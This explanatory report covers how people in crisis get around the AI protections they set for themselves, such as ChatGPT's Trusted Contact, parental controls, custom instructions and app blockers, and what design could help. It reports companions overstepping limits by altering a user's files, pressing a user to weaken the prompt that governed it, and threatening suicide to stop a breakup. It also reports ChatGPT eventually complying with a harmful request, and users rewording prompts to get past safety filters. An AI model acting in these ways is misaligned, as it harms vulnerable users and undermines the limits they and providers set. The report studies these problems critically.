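# How people in crisis get around AI safeguards they set for themselves, and what can be done about it

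## What is a self-set AI protection, and what counts as getting around it?

A self-set AI protection is a restriction or alert that a person chooses in advance for their own later use of an AI system. For example, a person might tell a chatbot to refuse a certain topic, block an app on their own phone, or name a friend who will get a message if a conversation turns alarming. People need these protections because they talk to chatbots when they are unwell, often without having planned to. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites one interview study in which nobody had first come to a chatbot for mental health support, and two others in which people mostly turned to one in moments of intense distress, when they could find or afford nothing else. Some people set up protections once they are well again, but may want to remove them in the next crisis. A crisis here means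 a period of acute distress, including suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, in which a person may choose against their settled wishes.

Ruth, an invented user, has bipolar disorder and has been through two depressions and one manic episode. During a calm week, she changes the settings of the AI assistant she uses for work. She names her sister as her supporter, whom the company will contact if Ruth's messages suggest that she is in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for adults. She also tells the assistant to refuse to discuss a subject she keeps returning to when she is low. Then she deletes a companion app and blocks her phone from reinstalling it. Five weeks later, at two in the morning, she wants to undo all of it. She understands what the settings do and remembers why she chose them, but tonight she thinks her reasons were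 bad.

### Whose rule it is

Some restrictions are set by someone other than the person they apply to. Ruth had no part in the company's rules, which make its assistant decline some requests from every user, or from every user in a certain class. Such a rule is a provider-set safeguard. Her teenage nephew's account has controls that his mother chose for him.

In the story behind this subject, Ulysses restricts both himself and other people. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which he must sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, orders them to ignore him if he begs for release, and stops their ears with wax. The political theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this scene, and later, in *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster,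 2000), pointed out that the wax restricted the rowers rather than Ulysses. By then Elster had come to think that constitutions, which he had once treated as self-binding, are more often attempts to bind other people.

If a company switches a restriction on by default and lets users switch it off, the restriction is a provider-set safeguard, whatever its name in the menu. Ruth's protections are self-set because they would not exist if she had not asked for them.

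The distinction matters because it affects how hard a protection is to get around. When the nephew gets around his mother's controls, he defies someone who can refuse to relax them. Ruth wrote her own rule, so she knows roughly what triggers it and how to turn it off, and she has every ordinary right to change her own settings. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described the difficulty in terms of promises. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so if Ruth promises herself something, she can release herself whenever she likes.

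Schelling described American law as following the same logic. A guest at a weight-loss farm could agree that the farm would earn no fee unless it kept him there, but he could not give the management power to hold him once he asked to leave. Enlisting in the army, however, was binding because the army had its own interest in the contract. A company that runs a chatbot has no similar interest in holding Ruth to her restriction, and if anything it has a commercial reason to let her back in. An outsider who enforces the restriction to help Ruth is siding with her earlier wishes against her present ones, and which of these has the better claim is a moral question that the definitions don't settle.

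### Why a person would tie their own hands

Economists call an arrangement like Ruth's a commitment device because it makes a later choice harder or impossible for the person who set it up. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, add two conditions. The arrangement must mainly help the person carry out a plan that might fail because of their own behaviour, rather than because of prices or other people. It must also have no strategic purpose towards anyone else. Whether an arrangement qualifies therefore depends on why the person made it. If Ruth had deleted the companion app to free space on her phone, or had named her sister only to end an argument with her, the same actions would not have created a commitment device.

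Bryan and his co-authors also place these devices on a scale from soft to hard. Breaking a soft commitment brings little more than a bad conscience. Breaking a hard one brings a real penalty, and the hardest commitments remove the option entirely. A reminder that Ruth can dismiss with a tap is soft. A restriction that she can loosen only with her sister's agreement is much harder. It resembles the first tactic Schelling lists in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, which is letting somebody else hold your car keys. The list also includes keeping the tempting thing out of the house, which is what Ruth did with the app, and submitting to surveillance, which is roughly what an alert to a supporter involves.

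Proposals for AI and digital services have so far been towards the less binding end of the scale. Pendse, Gergle and their co-authors suggest that a chatbot could lead willing users through an advance directive, in which users describe the behaviour that tends to signal a crisis and say what they would want then, such as extra reality-checking or a nudge to talk to someone they trust. An earlier paper, *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues, 2024), proposes a digital version of the psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which a person states treatment preferences before a crisis. The digital version would let users revoke earlier consent to the use of their data. Neither paper tests its proposal on users. The self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, is at the most binding end. In it, a person asks others to follow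 the directive even if that person later objects. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, calls it a particularly controversial device, most often discussed in connection with mental illness.

People would not need these protections if they merely wanted different things at different times. Schelling uses a hotel room to distinguish ordinary changes of mood from cases that call for a commitment device. One traveller expects to enjoy the late film and makes sure the room has a television. Another expects to want the film just as much, and so asks for a room without one. Only the second is trying to defeat a later wish. This is preference reversal, in which a person prefers one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, and wants in advance to stop themselves from acting on the later preference.

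Impatience is the best-understood cause. People give extra weight to whatever is immediate, and that extra weight drops quickly with delay. In Andreou's example of saving for retirement, a person would rather spend a little money today than put it aside for twenty years, yet sincerely prefers to save from the next pay packet. When that pay packet arrives, they again prefer to spend. Discounting the future at a steady rate would not produce this pattern, because the person would prefer the same option for both pay days.

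The mechanism does not seem to need much reflection. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, describes an experiment in which pigeons chose between a small immediate food reward and a larger one a few seconds later. They nearly always took the small one. When the birds could peck several seconds ahead to make the small reward unavailable, some came to do so regularly. They did not do it when the peck had no effect, or when they could peck only very shortly before the choice. Ainslie's result fits an ordinary evening when Ruth means to stop chatting at eleven and is still there at one, but it fits her bad night less well.

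### Hot and cold states

Part of the trouble that night is that relief is close and the morning far away, but the way she weighs things has also changed. George Loewenstein, an economist who studies emotion and choice, distinguishes "hot" states such as craving, pain or fear from "cold" ones, and argues that people in either state misjudge the other. The reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* reports an experiment he ran with Michael Sayette and others, in which smokers in a cold state underestimated how much they would value smoking at a later session. People in a hot state, meanwhile, tend to believe that their present preferences will last.

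If this carries over, Ruth is likely to choose too weak a protection in her calm week, and at two in the morning she will be too sure that she will feel the same tomorrow. But craving a cigarette is very different from being in a suicidal crisis. Pendse and colleagues bring together clinical research that is closer to such a crisis, in which distress makes people more alert to threat, quicker to jump to conclusions and more likely to fall back on habit. Distress also alters their sense of time and makes new information harder to take in. Those studies did not look at whether people in distress keep to restrictions they set for themselves.

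Schelling compares a half-awake person to someone whose map of preferences is only partly lit, and an overexcited person to someone whose map is fully lit but glaringly bright in places. The first may resemble Ruth's depressions and the second her mania, and each would lead her away from the choice she made in spring. She need not be incoherent in either state. Schelling opens with the example of Captain Ahab pleading with his sailors not to cauterise his wound, and insists that Ahab understood perfectly well what was at stake.

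The earlier decision isn't always made calmly either. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003), an article on the ambiguities of precommitment, describes the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision that prevents hot ones. A person who locks everything down the morning after a frightening night is also acting in a hot state, and may later regret how strict the limits are.

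### The routes round a protection

Ruth has five ways to get what she ruled out:

- She can switch the protection off, or ask the assistant to do it for her.
- She can open a new account, which carries none of her settings.
- She can change to another app or model that the protection does not reach.
- She can rephrase a request so that it falls outside the restriction.
- She can keep her distress to herself, so that nothing sets off the alert.

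A disabling attempt is any request or action by a user to remove or weaken their own protection, and the provider can usually see it. Opening a new account or switching to another app is displacement. It leaves the original protection in place, and the old account's records will show no sign of trouble. A single unprotected route is enough to defeat the protection. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes a contest between two selves in which the "straight" one is in command most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the plan.

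Studies of related problems have found people rewording what they say or holding it back. In two of the interview studies that Pendse, Gergle and their co-authors cite, users reworded their prompts to get past safety mechanisms and discuss sensitive mental health topics. Users in other interviews disguised parts of their experience because they feared losing their privacy. The 2024 paper by Pendse and colleagues cites a survey in which people who had used suicide hotlines said they could not be honest about the extent of their suicidal thoughts. A core reason was that hotlines were unclear about when they would send emergency services without consent. The chatbot users faced safeguards set by providers and the callers feared a hotline's policy, so these findings show that people in distress do these things, but not how often they do them to get around rules they set for themselves.

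### Circumvention and change of mind

Circumvention means getting what a protection was meant to prevent, either while the protection is in force or just after it ends. Without the second case, switching a protection off would never count as circumvention, because the protection would no longer be in force. If Ruth asks the assistant to lift the topic restriction but changes her mind and goes to bed, she has tried to disable the protection but hasn't circumvented it, because she never got what it was meant to prevent.

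The definition still has to leave room for people to change their minds, and a small model from Bryan and his co-authors shows why this is hard. Before a ten-mile run, Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Let B be the true benefit of running and C the true cost. Before the run, she believes the benefit is greater (B₀ > C₀). On the road she will believe the opposite (B₁ < C₁), and without the contract she would walk. The contract keeps her running if the fine is large enough (B₁ + 1000 > C₁), but it helps her only if running is also truly worth it (B > C). The contract fails if the fine is too small, because she walks and loses the money. It also fails if she was wrong about the cost when she signed and it keeps her running when she would be better off walking.

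The second failure is the interesting one for Ruth. Bryan and colleagues remark that it is natural to suppose Rachel knows more about how much running hurts while she is running, since people forget pain. But an observer sees only two conflicting choices, which do not show when she was better informed. A log of changes to Ruth's settings has the same limitation. If she drops the topic restriction because she has found that it also blocks conversations that help her, she has revised her plan with a better understanding of the restriction's drawbacks. If she has learnt nothing since spring and only her state has changed, dropping it to discuss the restricted topic is circumvention.

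People do sometimes learn something true on a bad night, though, so asking whether they have new information cannot settle every case. A workable rule is to count a change as a revision when the person makes it outside a crisis and for reasons that apply to future nights as much as to the present one. Ruth can wait until the following week to act on whatever she learns at two in the morning. The rule is only for classifying changes, and a person who gets around a protection is not necessarily mistaken.

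Some use fits neither category because the protection was never meant to cover it. Three less obvious cases show how the parts of the definition work together.

Suppose first that Ruth's topic restriction has a cooling-off delay, a fixed wait between her request to loosen it and the change taking effect. She makes the request at two in the morning, waits the full day in the same despair, and then goes straight to the subject she had barred. Although she followed her own procedure, this is still circumvention, because the restriction was in force until a moment ago, she is still in crisis, and she gets exactly what she had meant to keep from herself. In the provider's records, it would look like an ordinary change of settings.

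On another night she tells the assistant how low she feels, and the restriction, which blocks more than she intended, cuts the conversation off. She rewords her message to leave out the phrase that triggered the refusal and asks for help getting through to the morning. This is not circumvention, because she meant to bar only one subject and is asking for comfort. An automated count would probably include her anyway, because she rephrased a refused message. The refusal is a good reason to redraw the restriction when she is well.

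The hardest case comes in June, when Ruth has slept four hours a night for a week and feels better than she has in years. One afternoon she cancels the alert to her sister, with a polite note saying she has outgrown it. Unlike on the bad night, she is cheerful, it is daytime, and her reasons concern the future. If she is entering a manic episode and set the alert partly with mania in mind, she is in a crisis as defined here, and it is circumvention if the episode continues without her sister hearing of it. If she is simply well, cancelling the alert is a revision. Her sister might be able to tell which it is from a phone call. The company, which sees a polite request to change a setting, would very likely record a revision and might never have reason to correct the record.

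## What can a user set up in advance today, and how easily can it be undone?

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, lets an adult ChatGPT user name one person who may receive a message when a conversation suggests a serious risk of suicide. The user can remove that person at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies the person removed. If Ruth had set this up with her sister, her sister would find out about the cancelled alert even if Ruth never mentioned it. Most of the other protections an adult can set up are just as easy to undo, and usually nobody else finds out.

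### From invitation to alert

Ruth enters her sister's name and email address in the settings, preferably with a phone number, and ticks a consent box. Her sister then has one week to accept the invitation, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. Her sister doesn't need a ChatGPT account, but the alert isn't active until she accepts. If she declines, Ruth cannot invite her again, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

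Nothing more happens until OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a conversation in which Ruth may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then tells her that it may notify her sister, encourages her to contact her sister herself, and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If they also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends her sister a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asking her to check in with Ruth. The message includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

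This would cover only part of what Ruth wants. The launch announcement mentions self-harm and the help pages mention suicide, but neither mentions mania. If Ruth wrote cheerfully about her grand plans at four in the morning, the alert would probably not go off.

On her bad night, a review that took the full hour would end at about three, when her sister is likely to be asleep. OpenAI warns users that a Trusted Contact may not be reachable right away and that the feature is not an emergency service. At launch, the company described serious safety situations as rare but gave no figures for false alarms or for crises its monitoring misses.

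### Between the warning and the alert

Ruth always gets a warning before her sister can be alerted. OpenAI states that if she sees no warning, the conversation will not go to human review and her sister will not hear of it. Warning Ruth first respects her privacy and may prompt her to ring her sister herself, which would be better than an automated message. But it also gives her time, perhaps most of an hour, to open her settings and remove her sister before any alert is sent.

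OpenAI's help pages from the summer of 2026 do not make clear whether removing the contact at that point stops the alert. If ChatGPT checks who the contact is only when it sends the message, removing her sister would cancel the alert, and Ruth could switch off the protection on the kind of night she set it up for. If ChatGPT sets the recipient when it flags the conversation, her sister would still get the alert, even though Ruth had withdrawn her consent before the company shared anything about her. Some users would want that, but others would see it as a betrayal. Users need to know which of the two they are agreeing to, and one line on the setup screen would be enough to tell them.

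### Leaving, editing and starting again

To remove her sister as her trusted contact on an ordinary day, Ruth selects "Remove" and confirms. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* lists no waiting period, but her sister receives a brief notice that she is no longer the contact. Only that notice distinguishes leaving Trusted Contact from changing any other setting. The removal might be a warning sign, and a sister who knows Ruth well could ring her.

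However, the notice is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* states that a removal can have different causes, such as the contact being ineligible because of their age or the user choosing to remove them. Ruth also cannot edit her sister's details, so to change a phone number she has to remove her sister and invite her again. Her sister may therefore get the same notice whether Ruth removed her in despair or only to update her number.

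Removing a contact is also much quicker than restoring one. If Ruth removes her sister at two in the morning and regrets it a few hours later, the alert stays off until her sister accepts a new invitation. Ideally, a protection meant for crises would be quick to restore and slower to remove.

Leaving takes the sister longer than it takes Ruth. Once the sister has accepted, she has to write to OpenAI's support team to leave, and OpenAI allows up to a week for this to take effect. Ruth would then be told only that her contact can't take part at this time and that she could choose someone else.

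Ruth can also keep her sister as her trusted contact and use a different account. Each personal account can have its own trusted contact, and OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile* explains that each account keeps its own chats, memory and settings. A second account is free, and a user can stay signed in to two at once, for example to separate work from private life. Ruth's sister would get no alerts from the second account and no notice that Ruth had started using it. Ruth could name her sister there too, but she would have to think of it in advance.

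Ruth first set up her alert on the assistant she uses for work. ChatGPT offers Trusted Contact only on personal accounts, not in shared workspaces for businesses and schools. If her employer supplies the account, she cannot add her sister as her trusted contact.

### What a teenager can undo

ChatGPT's parental controls are strict but easy to remove. While the two accounts are linked, Ruth's nephew cannot change any setting that his mother manages, including quiet hours, when he cannot use ChatGPT at all. But according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, he can unlink the accounts at any time, and his mother then stops receiving safety alerts and loses control of the settings, so she can no longer impose quiet hours.

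If the son unlinks his account, ChatGPT notifies his mother. OpenAI promised this notice when it launched the controls, and acknowledged that determined people can bypass its guardrails (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). The mother's notice is more useful than the one Ruth's sister would get, because it tells her that her son ended the link himself. She can also insist that he link the accounts again, while Ruth's sister can only ask.

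Unlinking does not turn the nephew's account into an adult one either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. That version's safeguards are provider-set and do not depend on the link with a parent. An adult who leaves Trusted Contact keeps the safeguards that apply to everyone, but loses the only one that would have alerted somebody who knows her.

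ChatGPT ends parental controls when it identifies the account holder as an adult, and it notifies both the parent and the account holder. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the account holder can set them up again by accepting a new invitation from a parent. An eighteen-year-old who did so would be choosing a protection whose settings a parent manages. This seems to be the closest ChatGPT comes to letting another person restrict an adult's use. The parent still wouldn't control the unlock if the young adult could unlink the accounts as easily as before.

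### A switch for sensitive content

Adults with personal accounts can also restrict content in ChatGPT's safety settings. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that may make the model answer more cautiously about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, unhealthy dieting and similar material. Adults can turn it on or off, while teenagers have it on by default and cannot turn it off themselves. OpenAI warns that a change may not take effect right away, but it sets no fixed waiting period and does not mention notifying anyone.

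OpenAI chose the topics the switch covers, so it would suit someone recovering from an eating disorder better than it suits Ruth, who wants to block one particular subject. A change to the setting may also apply only to new conversations. If so, a conversation Ruth began before turning the setting on might remain unrestricted, and after turning it off she could avoid the restriction by starting a new chat.

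### Protections written as instructions

Ruth would have to write the restriction herself to bar her own subject. Many assistants let users write custom instructions, which the service passes to the model with each conversation. Companion apps have similar fields for describing a character and how it should behave. Ruth might use one of these to ask the model not to discuss her subject, however she raises it.

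A custom instruction works only while the model follows it. Blocking software on a phone keeps an app from opening whatever the user types, but a custom instruction is just more text for the model to take into account, and the model may weigh it against everything else in the conversation. If Ruth asks at two in the morning to set the instruction aside, the model has two conflicting requests from her, and the second is more recent and probably more urgent. She can also delete the instruction herself.

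In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied companions and assistants that can act without waiting for a message. They read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants, one borderline case and three components. They concluded that whether a limit held depended on whether the program enforced it or it was only written as an instruction in the prompt.

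Most of the limits studied concerned when a system may contact its user. In the assistant Sentient, the program holds back notifications during quiet hours. In GAIA, another assistant, a prompt asks the model not to repeat an offer the user has declined, so the refusal lasts only as long as the model complies. A third assistant, Leon, combines the two. If a model judges that the user has refused a suggestion, the system makes similar suggestions less often. This rule lasts, but the model could mistake a hesitant answer such as "maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognize it as one.

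Defaults also matter. Staying away from a companion for a while is about the simplest protection a user can choose, but some systems could undermine it by messaging first, without the user doing anything. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat wakes a model after a period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone unless the model gives an explicit signal to stay quiet. Miru, a companion app, treats a long silence as a reason to send a greeting.

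Asking a companion to forget a painful subject is not dependable protection either. Feng and colleagues found that in most of the projects, correcting or deleting a memory did not immediately remove the record. Ombre Brain, a memory component, lets memories fade over time unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A subject that Ruth returns to whenever she is low would probably be all three.

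Users cannot tell from a conversation whether a program enforces a companion's promise to drop a subject or the model has only produced a reassuring sentence. The same distinction applies to topic restrictions, which also rest on either code or instructions. But Feng and colleagues did not run the systems or examine protections for crises, so they do not estimate how often a model would break Ruth's rule. Commercial products, whose code they could not inspect, may also work differently.

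Their interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own companions suggest how such rules work in practice. Nine of the women described the companion as a romantic partner. One asked her companion to make deletions and changes after it disclosed her occupation in a forum post. It generally consulted her from then on, but this informal agreement depended on the companion keeping to it. Another woman set an enforced limit that restricted her companion to reading files, but only after it had altered some on her computer and cut off its own messaging connection.

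A third woman's companion told her that the prompt governing it was too controlling, and she deleted much of the prompt at what she called the companion's "strong suggestion". Feng and colleagues do not consider this harmful in itself, but they worry about what would happen if companies made such requests more persuasive. The worry is more immediate for self-set protections, because a companion that was asked to keep to a limit may later tell the user, when they are lonely, that the limit is unfair to both of them.

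Among other remedies, Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store a user's refusals as fixed rules in the software, which the model cannot break. That would make Ruth's topic restriction more reliable while it is on, but it would not stop her from switching it off, which may take only seconds.

### Other companies, app blockers and the law

It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Anthropic, Character.AI or Replika offers adults an equivalent of Trusted Contact. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* mentions a similar tool, an Instagram feature announced by Meta in February 2026 that alerts parents when teenagers repeatedly search for material about suicide. Ruth could not use it to restrict herself on a chatbot. She might not be able to recreate her settings if she moved to another company's assistant.

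A general app blocker runs on a phone or computer and does not depend on what the AI company offers. It stops chosen apps or websites from opening, at set hours or altogether. This gives an adult something like the quiet hours in ChatGPT's parental controls. But it blocks the whole app or website, so it would also shut Ruth out of her harmless chats, including one in which she might have asked for help.

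How hard a blocker is to undo depends mostly on who can unlock it. If Ruth knows the passcode, she can lift the block about as easily as she could remove her sister from ChatGPT, but if only her sister knows it, Ruth has to ask her first. Either way, the block covers only the devices and services on its list. Deleting the companion app is weaker still, because her account usually survives and she can reinstall the app within minutes unless new installations are blocked.

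The law seems to do little for adults who want to set their own restrictions. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbot platforms. Feng and colleagues say it focuses largely on making sure users know they are talking to an AI, which is very different from requiring platforms to let adults restrict themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, but an inquiry does not oblige companies to offer anything. It is uncertain whether any law elsewhere requires an opt-in protection for adults.

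The table compares the protections that Ruth or her nephew could have, assuming that they stay on the same account and device.

| Protection | What it does | Who can undo it | How fast | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | May alert one chosen adult to a serious suicide concern, after human review | The user or the contact | User: no waiting period listed. Contact: up to a week | The contact if the user removes them; the user if the contact leaves |
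| ChatGPT parental controls | Let a parent manage a teenager's settings and receive safety alerts | The teenager or the parent, by unlinking | At any time | The parent, if the teenager unlinks |
| "Reduce sensitive content" on an adult's personal account | Makes answers more cautious on topics that OpenAI chose | The user | No fixed waiting period, though a change may not take effect at once or may reach only new chats | OpenAI mentions no notice to anyone |
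| Custom instruction or companion prompt | Asks the model to avoid a topic or behave in a certain way | The user; it also fails if the model does not follow it | As soon as the user edits it or the model departs from it | Usually nobody |
| Rule in the code of a self-built companion | Makes the program block an action | Anyone who can change the code or settings | Depends on the person's access and skill | Nobody, unless the builder adds a notice |
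| App blocker | Stops listed apps or sites from opening on a device | Whoever holds the passcode | Minutes if the user holds it; otherwise when the other person agrees | The other person, if they hold the passcode |
| Deleting an app | Removes it from one device | The user | Minutes | Usually nobody |

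## How and why do people in distress get around protections?

Most of the evidence on people getting around their own AI protections comes from Reddit, where people trying to quit chatbots describe deleting an app and then reinstalling it, often when they feel low. There seems to be no comparable research on Ruth's other two protections, the topic restriction and the alert to her sister. Researchers and journalists have reported on people disguising their requests, but only to get around safeguards set by providers, and part of that evidence comes from a lawsuit whose two sides disagree about what happened.

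### Deleting an app and reinstalling it

The Reddit users who deleted their apps were trying to protect themselves. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied 318 posts by users aged 13 to 17 on the forum for Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. One teenager had deleted the app many times but always reinstalled it when feeling low. Another tended to reinstall it shortly after trying to quit. The researchers explain that the app had become a way of coping, so quitting failed whenever the teenager's mood got worse. Ruth, who deleted her companion app in a calm week, would face the same problem on her bad night.

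Fifteen of the 318 posts, or 4.7%, describe a relapse. The researchers found the posts by searching the forum for words such as "obsess" and "quit", using a language model to pick out those a teenager had probably written, and checking the results by hand. The 4.7% is not an estimate of how many teenagers relapse after quitting, because many of the posts come from people who were worried about their use but had not yet tried to stop, and teenagers who quit without difficulty had little reason to post. Measuring how often people get around a protection would require a known group of people who had all set the same one.

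Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) coded 334 posts and comments by adults and teenagers on 14 Reddit forums for *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Of the 197 that described symptoms of addiction, 45 (23%) mentioned relapse. That is nearly five times the share among the teenagers' posts, but the two figures measure different things. Shen and colleagues count any inability to cut down voluntarily as relapse, even in people who never managed to stop. Their percentage also leaves out entries with no symptoms, and would be about 13% if it covered all 334.

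Their figures on attempts to quit are more useful here. In twenty-eight entries, people rated an attempt to cut down or stop, often by deleting an app or an account. They said it had helped in thirteen cases and had not in fifteen. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop. Deleting an account destroys more than deleting an app, but it is little protection if opening a new one is free. Another person downloaded a favourite chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room, used it for the 25 minutes they were there, felt guilty and uninstalled it.

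People who replaced the chatbot with something else reported better results. Users absorbed in roleplay described hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories, as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. Spending time with other people helped all four users who had treated a chatbot as a companion, but none of the three roleplayers who tried it. These are tiny groups of people who chose to write about themselves. Still, the pattern makes sense, because deleting an app removes a source of comfort without reducing the need for it. If Ruth has nothing else to turn to at two in the morning, reinstalling the app may be the easiest thing she can do.

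A third Reddit study is less useful here than you might expect from its size. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used language models to sort posts from two forums about the harms of AI. It put 153 posts, about 13%, in a category that combines relapse with recovery and support, so a post reporting a month away from chatbots could be in the same category as one from someone who had just gone back.

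### Moving to another service

The Reddit studies also contain a few cases of displacement, though mostly in response to safeguards set by providers. In the study by Namvarpour and colleagues, six posts by teenagers mention trying similar sites after Character.AI changed or restricted its service, and seventeen describe leaving because it had become too censored. One person quoted by Shen and colleagues grew frustrated with Character.AI's filters, found a service without them, and described their use there as spiralling.

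So a restriction may lead one user to stop and another to go somewhere worse. The studies cannot show which is more common, because the researchers did not follow users after they left. Attachment may limit displacement. One teenager who had tried other apps was unhappy about leaving behind the character they cared about most. Ruth's work assistant is easier to replace, because on a bad night she wants to discuss a subject, which many chatbots could do. Her topic restriction is probably more likely to lead to displacement than a teenager's decision to give up one character.

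### Companions that make it harder to leave

Some people who decide to leave a chatbot then have to get past its messages. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Six had ended the relationship, and 13 of the 16 shared excerpts from their chats. The decision to leave is a self-set safeguard only in a loose sense, since most participants did not describe setting up anything to enforce it.

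One woman had planned to delete her companion app after an exam, when she felt she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later to find old chats for the study, the companion greeted her by saying it had missed her. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid, another companion app, went back because the characters' moving faces and gestures seemed so lifelike.

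In the most extreme case, a woman tried to break up with a possessive AI companion and received a message threatening suicide. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she was wary of trying another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role the model was playing. The company's safeguards evidently did not prevent the message, though this does not prove that the company designed its product to respond this way.

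Character.AI's account-deletion screen is clearer evidence of a company's own choices. According to Shen and colleagues, it warned users that they would lose their characters, chats and memories, along with "the love that we shared". One user called this manipulative and worried that young people would reconsider at the last moment. It is reasonable to warn users about lost data, especially if they are deleting an account in a panic. That reason doesn't justify the appeal to shared love, which appears just as the user is trying to put a protection in place.

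Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. Their sample is small, some participants had already posted publicly about their AI relationships, and all participants chose which chats to share. The study also has no comparison with users whose companions accepted the ending, so it cannot show how many people return because of such messages. Still, it gives a reason to prefer protections that work outside the chatbot. If Ruth's phone blocks the companion app, she won't have to argue with the companion about whether the block is fair.

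### The Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign. OpenAI replied in November 2025, claiming that Adam had deliberately got around its safeguards. This is the best-known claim of its kind about a person in crisis, though it concerns safeguards set by the provider rather than by the user.

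According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, which draws on reports by NBC News and Bloomberg, OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes related to self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also said he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

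The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The family also accused the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public could not check how far Adam had disguised what he meant. The filing states OpenAI's defence and does not settle which account is right.

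OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and offered this as evidence that its safeguards had responded. The figure can also be used by the other side. If it is right, the system repeatedly picked up signs that he was at risk, whatever he did to hide them, and the referrals still did not get him the help he needed. A safeguard can recognise a crisis and still fail if it only repeats a suggestion that the person has already passed over.

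Adam did not choose OpenAI's terms of use to protect himself, so breaking them would reveal nothing about his settled wishes. Whether he broke them matters mainly for deciding who is legally responsible.

Apart from the lawsuit, research has shown that changing the context could defeat some self-harm safeguards in models available in 2025. OpenAI has since told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of risk and signs that build up over time (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*). According to the same report, most companies have tightened their safeguards in the past year. The older findings may therefore not describe current models, but a company's description of its training is no substitute for an independent retest.

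### Telling a chatbot and nobody else

Sophie Rottenberg, whose story NPR reported with her parents' help, told ChatGPT about thoughts she kept from the people around her. She was 29 and had moved in with her parents when her mental health got worse. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression, and she had a therapist and a best friend. None of them knew she was suicidal before she died in February 2025.

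Months later, her friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Sophie had asked to act as her therapist. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, it replied sympathetically and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help and a crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted the line. On another occasion, ChatGPT refused a harmful request at first but eventually complied, so the provider's safeguard failed without her having to leave the service.

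Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of this would have come out in Sophie's conversations with her family, friend or therapist. Nobody can know whether she is right, but the case shows that a caring and well-informed family can miss a crisis that is plain in a chat log. Ruth's sister may also know her well and not know what she types at night.

An alert such as Trusted Contact is meant to close this gap. Sophie died more than a year before OpenAI introduced it, and it is impossible to know whether she would have named anyone. Someone who is hiding their distress from everybody may see an alert as a threat. If Ruth confides in the assistant partly because her sister won't hear about it, an alert might lead her to say less, even though the alert relies on what she tells the assistant.

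### Relief, privacy and fear of what happens next

In their accounts, people who return to chatbots most often describe seeking relief. The teenagers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues wrote about using Character.AI to cope with stress, loneliness and low mood. Reinstalling the app may feel to such a user like looking for help, even if they deleted it because it was making their life worse.

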